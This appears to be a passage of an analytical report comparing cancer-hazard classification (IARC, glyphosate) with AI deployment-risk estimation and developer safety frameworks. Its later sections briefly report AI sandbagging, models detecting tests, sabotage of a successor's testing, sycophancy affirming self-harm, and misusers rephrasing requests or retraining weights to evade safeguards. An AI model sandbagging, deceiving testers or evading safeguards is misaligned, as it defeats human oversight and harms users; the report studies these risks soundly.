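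The ruling makes EPA's assessment more important, because juries can no longer act as a check on the label. If EPA underestimates a pesticide's risk, people who fall ill will have to sue on other grounds, such as a defective design. The ruling probably also weakens Proposition 65 for pesticides. Herz thinks its warnings are unlikely to survive for federally registered products, and Aidala and colleagues think the ruling gives companies new grounds to challenge them. California may still be able to require warnings on shop signs, because the Ninth Circuit held in 1992 that a sign in a shop is not part of a pesticide's labelling.

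On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades. Lieb (2026), in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*, reports average payments from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, their age at diagnosis and how ill they are. The settlement also covers people who develop the disease in future. Bayer denies that Roundup causes cancer, and neither the payments nor the Supreme Court's ruling is evidence of whether Roundup is a hazard.

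### The case against classifying by hazard

Boobis and colleagues made the best-known case against hazard classification in a 2016 article that called such schemes outmoded. They traced the schemes to a belief from the 1970s that chemicals divide neatly into carcinogens and non-carcinogens. Toxicologists have since found chemicals that cause tumours in animals only at high doses, by mechanisms that may not operate at lower doses. Hazard classification groups these with chemicals that damage DNA at very small doses.

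Boobis and colleagues gave the example of processed meat and mustard gas, which are in the same IARC group. A law that refers only to the group would treat the two alike, which no sensible policy would do. They warned that such laws cause needless alarm and expense, take useful products off the market and may push people towards substitutes that are worse for their health. They wanted assessors to consider hazard, potency and exposure together.

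IARC usually answers that others should do the rest of the assessment. That answer is incomplete, because IARC accepts in its Preamble that governments may act directly on a hazard finding. Since it approves of this shortcut, it should care whether its classification groups are suited to that use.

Potency is also easier to include than its absence from IARC's classifications might suggest. Even a rough scale, with each step meaning ten times more harm per dose, would separate mustard gas from bacon. For many Group 2B chemicals, however, the only figures would come from rodents given very high doses, so a potency rating might look far more reliable than it was.

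### The case for it

IARC has good reasons to classify hazards without estimating risk. Low exposures may be widespread, and nobody has measured exposure in many populations. A risk assessment is valid only for the exposures it covers. The FAO/WHO panel's finding on glyphosate applies to residues in food, so it doesn't cover a farm worker who sprays every week without gloves, in a country where nobody has measured how much gets through the skin. A hazard classification at least alerts that worker's employer, doctor and government to possible harm.

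Pearce and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred scientists, defended the Monographs similarly in 2015. They described identifying carcinogens as the scientific foundation for preventing cancer, and argued that disagreeing with IARC about one agent doesn't show that its method is biased. This is right up to a point, since assessors have no reason to estimate how potent an agent is until somebody suspects that it causes cancer.

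Another argument for keeping hazard classification separate from risk assessment is that it involves fewer choices, and outsiders can check it against published rules. A risk assessment depends on many choices, such as which curve to fit and whose exposure to count, and an interested party can influence any of them.

The two sides disagree more about law than about science. Boobis and colleagues argue persuasively that a government should seldom ban a useful product on hazard alone. That does not mean IARC should stop identifying hazards, because risk assessors would then have to do it themselves, perhaps less openly.

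### Who is making the arguments

The Washington Legal Foundation, which argues for business interests in the courts, published Schachtman's paper in May 2026. According to the paper, Schachtman has spent over 40 years working to make courtrooms "safer for companies that mine, manufacturer, and market". He urges American officials and judges to reconsider relying on IARC's classifications, and suggests that the US might withdraw its support for the Monographs.

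Some of the paper's criticisms are correct. IARC does keep its drafts and deliberations private, and a judge should not read "probably" as "more likely than not". Schachtman adds that the word may reflect very low certainty, but it may equally reflect high certainty.

Boobis's co-authors included current and former employees of the pesticide maker Syngenta. Monsanto influenced the evidence much more directly. In late 2025, a journal retracted a review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe. According to Food Safety Magazine, emails that emerged in the lawsuits suggested Monsanto employees had helped write it without acknowledgement. Bayer replied that the acknowledgements had disclosed Monsanto's role, which did not amount to authorship.

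Other defenders of IARC have interests too, besides the former Working Group members among Pearce's co-authors. Zhang has been a paid expert for people suing over glyphosate. Philip Landrigan, who told FactCheck.org that the 2025 rat study establishes that glyphosate causes cancer, advises the institute that carried it out. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was on the plaintiffs' legal team in the first Roundup trial, now heads the department that requested the NIEHS reviews.

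Both sides have many interests at stake, so their motives are a poor way to settle the dispute. Evidence that outsiders can examine is more useful, but they can't fully examine the unpublished company studies or the slides withheld by the Ramazzini Institute.

### What happened after two classifications

López-Lázaro cites indoor tanning as an example of hazard identification leading to prevention, because its use fell and restrictions were introduced after IARC's 2009 classification.

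Government action on tanning devices is a good example of prevention but a less clear example of acting on hazard alone, because IARC also reported a relative risk. People who began using the devices before age 30 had a 75% higher risk of melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer. With a lifetime risk of 2%, that would mean 15 extra cases per 1,000 users, more than from eating 50 g of processed meat a day. The governments that acted therefore had a fair idea of the size of the risk. Fashions and other health campaigns may also have contributed to the fall in tanning.

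IARC's classification of glyphosate led to a change in the product through lawsuits. In 2023 Bayer began selling American gardeners new weedkillers with other active ingredients to reduce its exposure to litigation, although EPA had not asked it to. Gardeners are better off only if the new ingredients do less harm than glyphosate, which can't be determined from IARC's evaluation of glyphosate.

### When each way of acting goes wrong

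| | Acting on the hazard | Acting on a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What the government must know | Whether the agent can cause cancer | Also its potency and people's exposure |
| Time needed | Short | Often years |
| Typical mistake | Restricting something that does little harm | Allowing something that does more harm than estimated |
| Who bears the cost | People who make or use it | People exposed to it |

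Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, is an example of the first kind of mistake. In 1977, after it caused bladder tumours in rats, American regulators proposed a ban. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label on products containing saccharin. Researchers later found that the tumours arose through a mechanism that does not operate in humans. IARC moved saccharin to Group 3 in 1999, and Congress removed the label the following year. The label did little harm, since people could still buy saccharin, but a ban would have taken a harmless product away from diabetics who had few alternatives at the time.

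Delay in regulating asbestos in the United States did far more harm. Nobody seriously doubted the hazard when EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. In 1991 an appeals court overturned most of the ban because EPA had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still imported, until 2024. Requiring regulators to account fully for risks, costs and alternatives before they act can delay protection for decades, even from a well-known carcinogen.

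How much a delay matters depends on how likely the chemical is to cause harm and what people would use instead. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chemical causes 100 cancers a year, and a risk assessment would take five years. Waiting for the assessment would result in 150 cancers on average (0.3 × 100 × 5). If people can easily do without the chemical, as they can do without sunbeds, that is a strong argument for acting at once. If they would switch to an untested substitute that is just as likely to cause as many cancers, an immediate ban would prevent none on average.

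A government can also take cheap precautions during the assessment. For a weedkiller, it could require gloves and closed cabs for the people who spray it, since they would benefit most if the hazard is real. It could then decide on a ban after someone has measured their exposure.

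## Estimating the deployment risk of an AI capability

Governments can also face the choice between acting on a hazard and waiting for a risk estimate with an artificial intelligence (AI) model. For example, a model that writes persuasive messages in dozens of languages could help a fraudster. Writing such messages is a capability, meaning something the model can do when testers fully draw out its abilities, whether or not anyone uses it that way. How much fraud results depends on who can use the model, for what, and under which safeguards. The deployment risk is the harm expected under these conditions.

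### How AI documents define hazard and risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review guided by over 100 experts, defines a hazard as "any event or activity that has the potential to cause harm" and risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm".

IARC defines risk only as the probability of harm. It can leave out severity because the harm is always cancer, although some cancers are deadlier than others. AI harms range from a $50 theft to an epidemic, so a probability alone would be of little use.

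The definition of hazard is less close to IARC's. A model that nobody is running is neither an event nor an activity, so strictly speaking it becomes a hazard only when somebody uses it. Other papers use the word more as IARC does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a model is safe, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives bleach, radioactive material and a swimming pool as examples of hazards, all of which can exist without harming anyone.

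The European Union's main document on the subject is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. It uses the Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, but its glossary has no entry for "hazard". The nearest term is "systemic risk source", meaning any factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or with others. These sources include a model's capabilities, its number of users and the way the developer releases it. A toxicologist would count the capabilities as part of the hazard, and the number of users and the method of release as part of the exposure.

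The term "systemic risk" can mislead readers because it has two meanings. In the Code, it means a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that come from the way AI changes behaviour and society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes that AI literature often uses "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines a threat as a hazard with intent. Under that definition, a fraudster using an AI model would be a threat, and the model would be a hazard.

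### Matching IARC's terms to AI

Some AI researchers have linked capabilities to hazards. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends assessing certain hazards by testing for dangerous capabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses "hazards" to mean dangerous capabilities or propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways).

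*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists factors that change the risk once a model is in use: the number of users, how much access they have, which uses the developer prohibits and how closely it monitors the model's output. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) borrows a four-part scheme from climate research: hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, meaning any measure that reduces the risk.

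The table extends these links to the other terms used for cancer. The pairings marked "analogy" do not come from the AI sources.

| Cancer | AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model | Analogy |
| Hazard: the agent can cause cancer | The model has a dangerous capability | Murray and colleagues |
| Potency: extra harm per dose | How much the model's help improves a user's chance of causing harm | Analogy |
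| Baseline risk | The user's chance without the model | Analogy |
| Exposure: how much reaches people | Access: how many people can use the model, how often and for what | Analogy |
| Protective measures, such as gloves | Safeguards, such as refusing requests or monitoring users | *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* |

Access to an AI model is only partly analogous to exposure to a carcinogen. Someone who eats bacon is also the person who may get cancer, but when a fraudster uses a model, somebody else loses the money. AI researchers usually use "exposure" to refer to the potential victims. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C²AIRA)* (2023) defines it as the people, property and systems within reach of a hazard. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* gives the example of building a chemical plant far from towns, which reduces exposure without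 making the chemicals any less dangerous. A full estimate therefore needs figures for both access and exposure, since a fraudster with access to the model still has to reach people who might pay.

Capability also matches IARC's idea of a hazard less closely than the table suggests. IARC's groups don't reflect potency, but a capability test usually measures how well a model performs, so it gives some idea of degree. But it doesn't show who will use the model or what would have happened otherwise. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) concludes that the results of capability tests "alone cannot express risk".

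### A worked example: fraud

Suppose that fraudsters make 10,000 attempts a year to trick people into sending money, and that 1% of the attempts succeed. A new model can write better messages, and its help raises the success rate to 3%. Fraudsters try to use the model in 30% of attempts, but its safeguards stop 80% of that help. The number of extra successes is:

attempts × share using the model × share of help that gets through × increase in success rate

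or 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 12. Without the model 100 attempts would have succeeded, so the total rises to 112.

Now suppose that fraudsters use the model in 60% of attempts and that it has no safeguards:

10,000 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.02 = 120

The capability is the same in both cases, but the extra harm is ten times as large in the second. Wider use doubles the extra harm, and the loss of the safeguards multiplies it by five. A newspaper could truthfully report in either case that AI triples a fraudster's chance of success, even though successful frauds rise by 12% in the first case and by 120% in the second.

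The calculation so far covers only frauds that people would have attempted anyway. A model may also tempt people who could not write a convincing message before, or let one person send far more of them. Each of these new attempts adds its full 3% chance of success, since without the model there would have been no attempt at all:

extra successes from new attempts = new attempts × success rate with help

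If the unprotected model leads to 1,000 new attempts, it adds 30 successes, for a total of 150. If the safeguards stop 80% of these newcomers and they give up, only 200 attempts go ahead and 6 succeed, which brings the total with safeguards to 18. Successes from new attempts could easily become the largest term. If automation made fraud so cheap that it led to 10,000 new attempts, these would add 300 successes, more than twice the 120 from better messages.

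Risk, as the AI documents define it, also depends on severity, which here is the loss per fraud. At an average loss of $2,000, 18 extra successes cost victims $36,000 and 150 cost them $300,000. The model might also help fraudsters pick richer victims, which would raise that average.

The example assumes that the fraudsters whom the safeguards stop cannot get the same help elsewhere. If they can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, many will switch to it, and the safeguards on the first model will prevent little fraud. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the amount by which releasing a model increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that it can let risk build up over successive releases.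 If ten models in a row each raise the success rate by 0.2 percentage points, each increase looks small, but together they raise the rate from 1% to 3%.

### From a test result to expected deaths

The fraud figures are invented, but a few researchers have tried to make this kind of estimate for real threats. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, considers a far rarer and deadlier harm than fraud, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. It estimates how much a worrying test result should change the assessed risk.

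The imagined result has two parts. In a randomised trial, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to complete a very demanding laboratory task, and a panel of experts judges the AI's help with planning an attack to be satisfactory. Righetti then estimated six quantities:

1. how many people there are with each level of training
2. what share of them would have the technical ability
3. what share would be caught or stopped anyway
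4. what share would try in a given year
5. how likely an attempt is to cause an epidemic
6. how many people the epidemic would kill.

The first five give the probability of an epidemic each year, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti took the estimates from past cases of bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. The brackets show 90% ranges:

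| | Without the AI help | With it, and no further safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Annual probability, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

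Expected deaths are an average. At a probability of 1.0% a year, about 99 years in 100 would have no such epidemic, and the remaining year could have millions of deaths.

Even in Righetti's model, risk does not rise in proportion to capability. The number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the probability of an epidemic grows only sevenfold. Most of the newly able people are science graduates, and Righetti assumed that they are less likely to try than the trained biologists who could already do it.

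The top of Righetti's range for deaths with AI help is about 250 times the bottom. The reviewers' similar medians are only mildly reassuring, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis and may have stayed close to it. The model is more useful for locating disagreements. Someone who thinks people are ten times less likely to try can divide the answer by ten and then argue about that one number.

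### Nine models of cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are common, so researchers have much more data on how often they occur and what they cost. Murray and colleagues, including several researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, modeled nine types of attack. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They first estimated these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then asked how each would change for attackers with AI that reaches a given score on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

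An attack has several steps and fails if any necessary step fails, so the researchers multiplied together the chances of success at each step. Modest help at every step can therefore raise the overall chance considerably. If an attack has five steps with a 50% chance each, it succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises every step to 60%, the attack succeeds almost 8% of the time (0.6⁵), or two and a half times as often. If AI makes one step certain without helping with the other four, the chance only doubles. A test of one skill can't distinguish these cases, which is one of the researchers' reasons for calling capability an imperfect proxy for risk.

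In seven of the nine models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. All four factors contributed to the increase, but in different attacks.

The estimates are less reliable than the arithmetic. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one of the models, which covers a ransomware attack on smaller businesses, because each person had to supply about 50 numbers with reasons. To scale up, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked its figures for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where both gave estimates, the human experts expected much larger increases in total damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions,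 and hope that publishing them will let other experts say where they disagree.

### Trials of people with and without AI

A randomised trial can measure one of these factors directly. Researchers give some participants an AI model, give the others only the internet, and compare how many complete a task. Bengio and colleagues call this an uplift study. Like a relative risk, its result depends on a comparison with an unexposed group.

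*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with their safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each result came from.

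Only 4 of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and its members tended to get further through the steps even when they didn't finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

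The trial is weak evidence that LLMs made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The confidence interval for those tasks is consistent with a completion rate of about 17% with LLMs, more than ten percentage points above the internet group's. That difference is as large as the increase in Righetti's imagined trial, though the tasks here were simpler and participants didn't have to obtain their own materials. Righetti was also a senior author of this trial.

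Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the study's LLM group and 12% of its internet group would complete the core tasks. Both forecasts were too high, and the expected gap of 15 percentage points did not appear. This is the study's most awkward result for risk modellers, because Righetti's model and the one by Murray and colleagues both depend on expert judgements like these.

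Hong and colleagues also looked for what toxicologists call a dose–response relationship. Participants who used LLMs more did no better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. The researchers take this as evidence against "a simple dose-response relationship", but confounding could equally explain it, since people who are struggling may ask for more help. To distinguish between these explanations, a trial would have to assign different amounts of LLM access at random, as researchers assign doses to rats.

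*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much bigger effect in a trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks. Access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4, and the absolute increase is about 12 percentage points.

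The two results are compatible, because answering questions about an experiment is different from performing it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone. Tests on a computer are probably a better guide to harms that require only a computer, such as fraud, but for harms that require laboratory work, these tests are likely to overstate what the model adds. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts find it hard to set a credible baseline in biology, partly because much laboratory skill is never written down.

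The models in the laboratory trial also date from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Where the comparison with cancer breaks down

In the fraud example, a person starts every attempt, just as a smoker lights every cigarette. An AI model may also act harmfully when nobody has asked it to. The Code lists tendencies that could lead to this, including misalignment with what people intend and resistance to having the model's goals changed. Chemicals have no such tendencies. The calculation for this kind of harm would start from the number of tasks people give the model and the chance that it acts harmfully during one. If it did so once in ten million tasks, a billion tasks a year would produce 100 incidents, but a developer who tested it on 10,000 tasks would almost certainly see none.

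Researchers have not settled whether such a tendency is part of the hazard or part of the probability of harm. Murray and colleagues count it as a hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it to judge how likely a capability is to cause harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* asks whether giving a model a badly specified goal is always a hazard, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming. When estimating risk, including the tendency matters more than how it is classified.

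The harm need not be dramatic, and it can occur without a scheming model, unusual abilities or users with bad intentions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect that the model had become excessively sycophantic, and it then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

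People who want to misuse a model can also adapt to its safeguards. A glove that keeps out 80% of a weedkiller this year will keep out about the same next year, but fraudsters look for ways around a model's safeguards. If they find ways to phrase their requests so that the safeguards stop only 40% of the help, the first fraud calculation gives 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.02 = 36 extra successes instead of 12, with no change in the model. Banks and the public can adapt as well and bring the success rate down again. The figure for safeguards therefore holds only for the time when it was estimated, and the Code asks developers to make sure that their safeguards hold up under deliberate attack.

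The 2025 and 2026 editions of the Singapore document both warn that a model may have a dangerous ability even if today's tests find no sign of it. Testers may not find the right instructions or give the model the right tools. Bengio and colleagues add that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, and a model may perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that passes is like an agent in IARC's Group 3, in that people can easily mistake a lack of evidence for safety.

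The Code tries to limit this problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, testers must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The developer must also allow a safety margin for anything the tests missed and for later improvements. Toxicology has no counterpart to the allowance for later improvements, because a given amount of benzene doesn't become more potent after it leaves the factory. Users can make a model more capable after its release by connecting it to new software or letting it run for longer.

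The Code's remedies for an unacceptable risk include withdrawing or recalling the model. This works when the developer runs the model on its own computers and can shut off access, but not once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone may have copied them. People can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. In the fraud example, a developer who publishes the weights should assume that the safeguards will eventually block none of the model's help with fraud.

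Counting only outside users would also misstate exposure to an unreleased model, because the developer's staff may already be using it to write code or test other models. The Code therefore includes the developer's own use and calls for a description of how the model helps to develop, oversee and evaluate other models. IARC similarly considers workers who make a food additive. Harm to those workers occurs in the factory, but a model that sabotaged its successor's testing could affect everyone who later used that successor.

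Finally, some harms are too rare to estimate from past frequencies. Suppose the world goes 50 years without an epidemic of the kind Righetti considered. If the true probability is 0.15% a year, the chance of this is 93% (0.9985⁵⁰). If it is 1.0% a year, the chance is still 61% (0.99⁵⁰). Fifty years without an epidemic would therefore barely help us distinguish the two probabilities, even though the higher one implies about seven times as many deaths.

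### Toxicologists face many of the same problems

Much of this list also applies to chemicals, so it does not rule out useful estimates of AI risk. Toxicologists often lack measurements of exposure, and the rat study behind the limit for aspartame was too small to detect a rare effect. Asbestos stays in buildings for decades after a ban, so it is not much easier to recall than a published model.

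Rare outcomes and unknown exposures are poor reasons to stop at the capability test. Toxicologists deal with these gaps by stating their assumptions and leaving a margin, such as the 100-fold margin in the limit for aspartame. An AI developer could likewise publish its estimate for each factor, with its range and supporting evidence. The fraud calculation would still be useful if its result were anywhere between 5 and 50, because it would show that safeguards make more difference than the number of users.

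Hostile intent is a more serious difference, because a margin based on past attacks may not hold against someone trying to get round it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* nevertheless treats attackers' behaviour as something to estimate, and security services have long had to do the same with terrorism. There is much less experience with models that behave differently when they detect a test.

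The speed at which AI changes may be the hardest problem in practice. IARC could use studies that followed people for many years because processed meat changed little in that time. Hong and colleagues had to add a new generation of ChatGPT partway through an eight-week trial, and by the time they published their results six months after it ended, developers had released newer models. An estimate of a model's deployment risk may therefore be out of date before anyone can check it against what happened, and the developer has to repeat it whenever the model, its safeguards or its users change.

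## How AI capability findings trigger safeguards and are reported

AI developers rarely wait for an estimate of deployment risk before they add safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework based on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. Like the EU's pesticide law, these frameworks base action on a finding about the hazard.

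### Three safety frameworks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

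The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep up the protections it activated in May 2025, or better ones |
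| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Stand in for the scarce experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting threats |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical AI development, among other measures |

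By Anthropic's definition, the pace doubles only if one year brings the progress that normally takes two. If effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace.

The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic no longer promises to follow them if its competitors don't. It argues that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The consequences of crossing a threshold are therefore less certain than they were in 2023.

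The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open up entirely new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in November 2026 that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

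The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company's tests use an alert threshold somewhat below each level, so that it has time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches it.

### The decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated its ASL-3 protections for the first time. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this ability out for every earlier model. It said it could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had the ability.

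That was enough because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version then in force, allowed the company to release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that came close needed the stronger protections even if it had not crossed them.

One test was a small trial in which people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63%. Even with the model's help, people without expertise made critical mistakes in their plans. Anthropic judged the result close enough to its threshold that it could not rule the ability out. This trial tested only planning, and the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer found no clear increase in the number of novices who completed the practical work.

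For deployment, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI models that read requests and answers as they appear and block those that could help someone make such weapons. For security, it made the model's weights harder to steal. Eight days before activating these protections, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under the influence of a state. The company called this a minor revision, but it made the standard easier to meet.

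Anthropic described the activation as precautionary and provisional, and left open a return to weaker safeguards if further tests were reassuring. The 2026 policy now commits the company to maintaining or improving the protections it activated.

### A weaker finding than "possibly carcinogenic"

IARC needs at least one positive finding, such as sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, to put an agent in Group 2B. "We cannot rule it out" is a weaker statement, since it is true of nearly everything in Group 3. If health agencies required protective measures against every agent that nobody has ruled out as a cause of cancer, they would have to act on almost all 498 agents in that group and many substances that IARC has never reviewed.

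IARC leaves an agent in Group 3 until there is evidence against it, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy required evidence in the model's favour before the company could use ordinary safeguards. These defaults reflect views about which mistake is worse, not scientific findings, and Anthropic had good reason to worry more about missing a danger. If Opus 4 was harmless, the classifiers used some computing power and annoyed some biologists by blocking their legitimate questions, but if it was dangerous, having no classifiers could have led to an epidemic.

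Anthropic's wording also understated its evidence. The model had helped in a trial, which is closer to what IARC would call limited evidence than to no evidence. "Cannot rule out" can describe a near miss like this one or a model that nobody has tested properly. Anthropic had a mild form of the testing problem itself. In October 2024, it acknowledged that some of its earlier tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

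A rule that depends on ruling out a capability also becomes less informative as models improve, because eventually no model passes. By February 2026 Anthropic had this problem with its threshold for automated research. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore turned to something more like a risk assessment, publishing a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work and committing to do the same for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

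### Size of ability and strength of evidence

IARC groups agents by how sure scientists are that they can cause cancer, whereas AI thresholds are based on how much a model can do. A model that could design a new biological weapon is more capable than one that could only help a novice with a known one, just as one carcinogen can be more potent than another. Greater certainty about what either model can do would not move it to a higher threshold.

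A model can therefore reach the same level of safeguards for quite different reasons:

| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ability below the threshold | Stronger safeguards, if the company cannot rule out that the ability is greater | Ordinary safeguards |
| Ability above the threshold | Stronger safeguards, if the company is cautious | Stronger safeguards |

Someone who hears only that a model "requires ASL-3" cannot tell which of these cases applies. OpenAI's labels have the same weakness. In July 2025 the company treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out computer tasks, as High capability in biology. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It was using a label for a level of ability to express uncertainty.

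News reports can leave out even more detail. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. A reader could take this to mean that the company had found a dangerous ability, failed to exclude one, or begun a review. People who read "Group 1" as a measure of danger mistake the strength of the evidence for the size of the risk. Someone who reads "High capability" as an established fact makes the reverse mistake, because they treat a label for the size of a risk as proof that the risk exists.

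Unlike the other thresholds, Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on exposure. It applies only to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so the policy's column is titled "Capability or usage threshold". The same model could be below this threshold when used in a chat window and above it when running the company's training programs.

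### Should developers limit models by perplexity?

In late 2026 the two companies disagreed in public about what a threshold should measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also includes OpenAI's own scores.

A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Suppose p is the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

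perplexity = 1 ÷ p

log-perplexity = −ln p

A lower log-perplexity means that a model predicts text better. A score of 0.904, roughly that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 40%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach 0.68 to 0.70, a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what those abilities will be. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, under which developers would commit to keeping log-perplexity above a certain level until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

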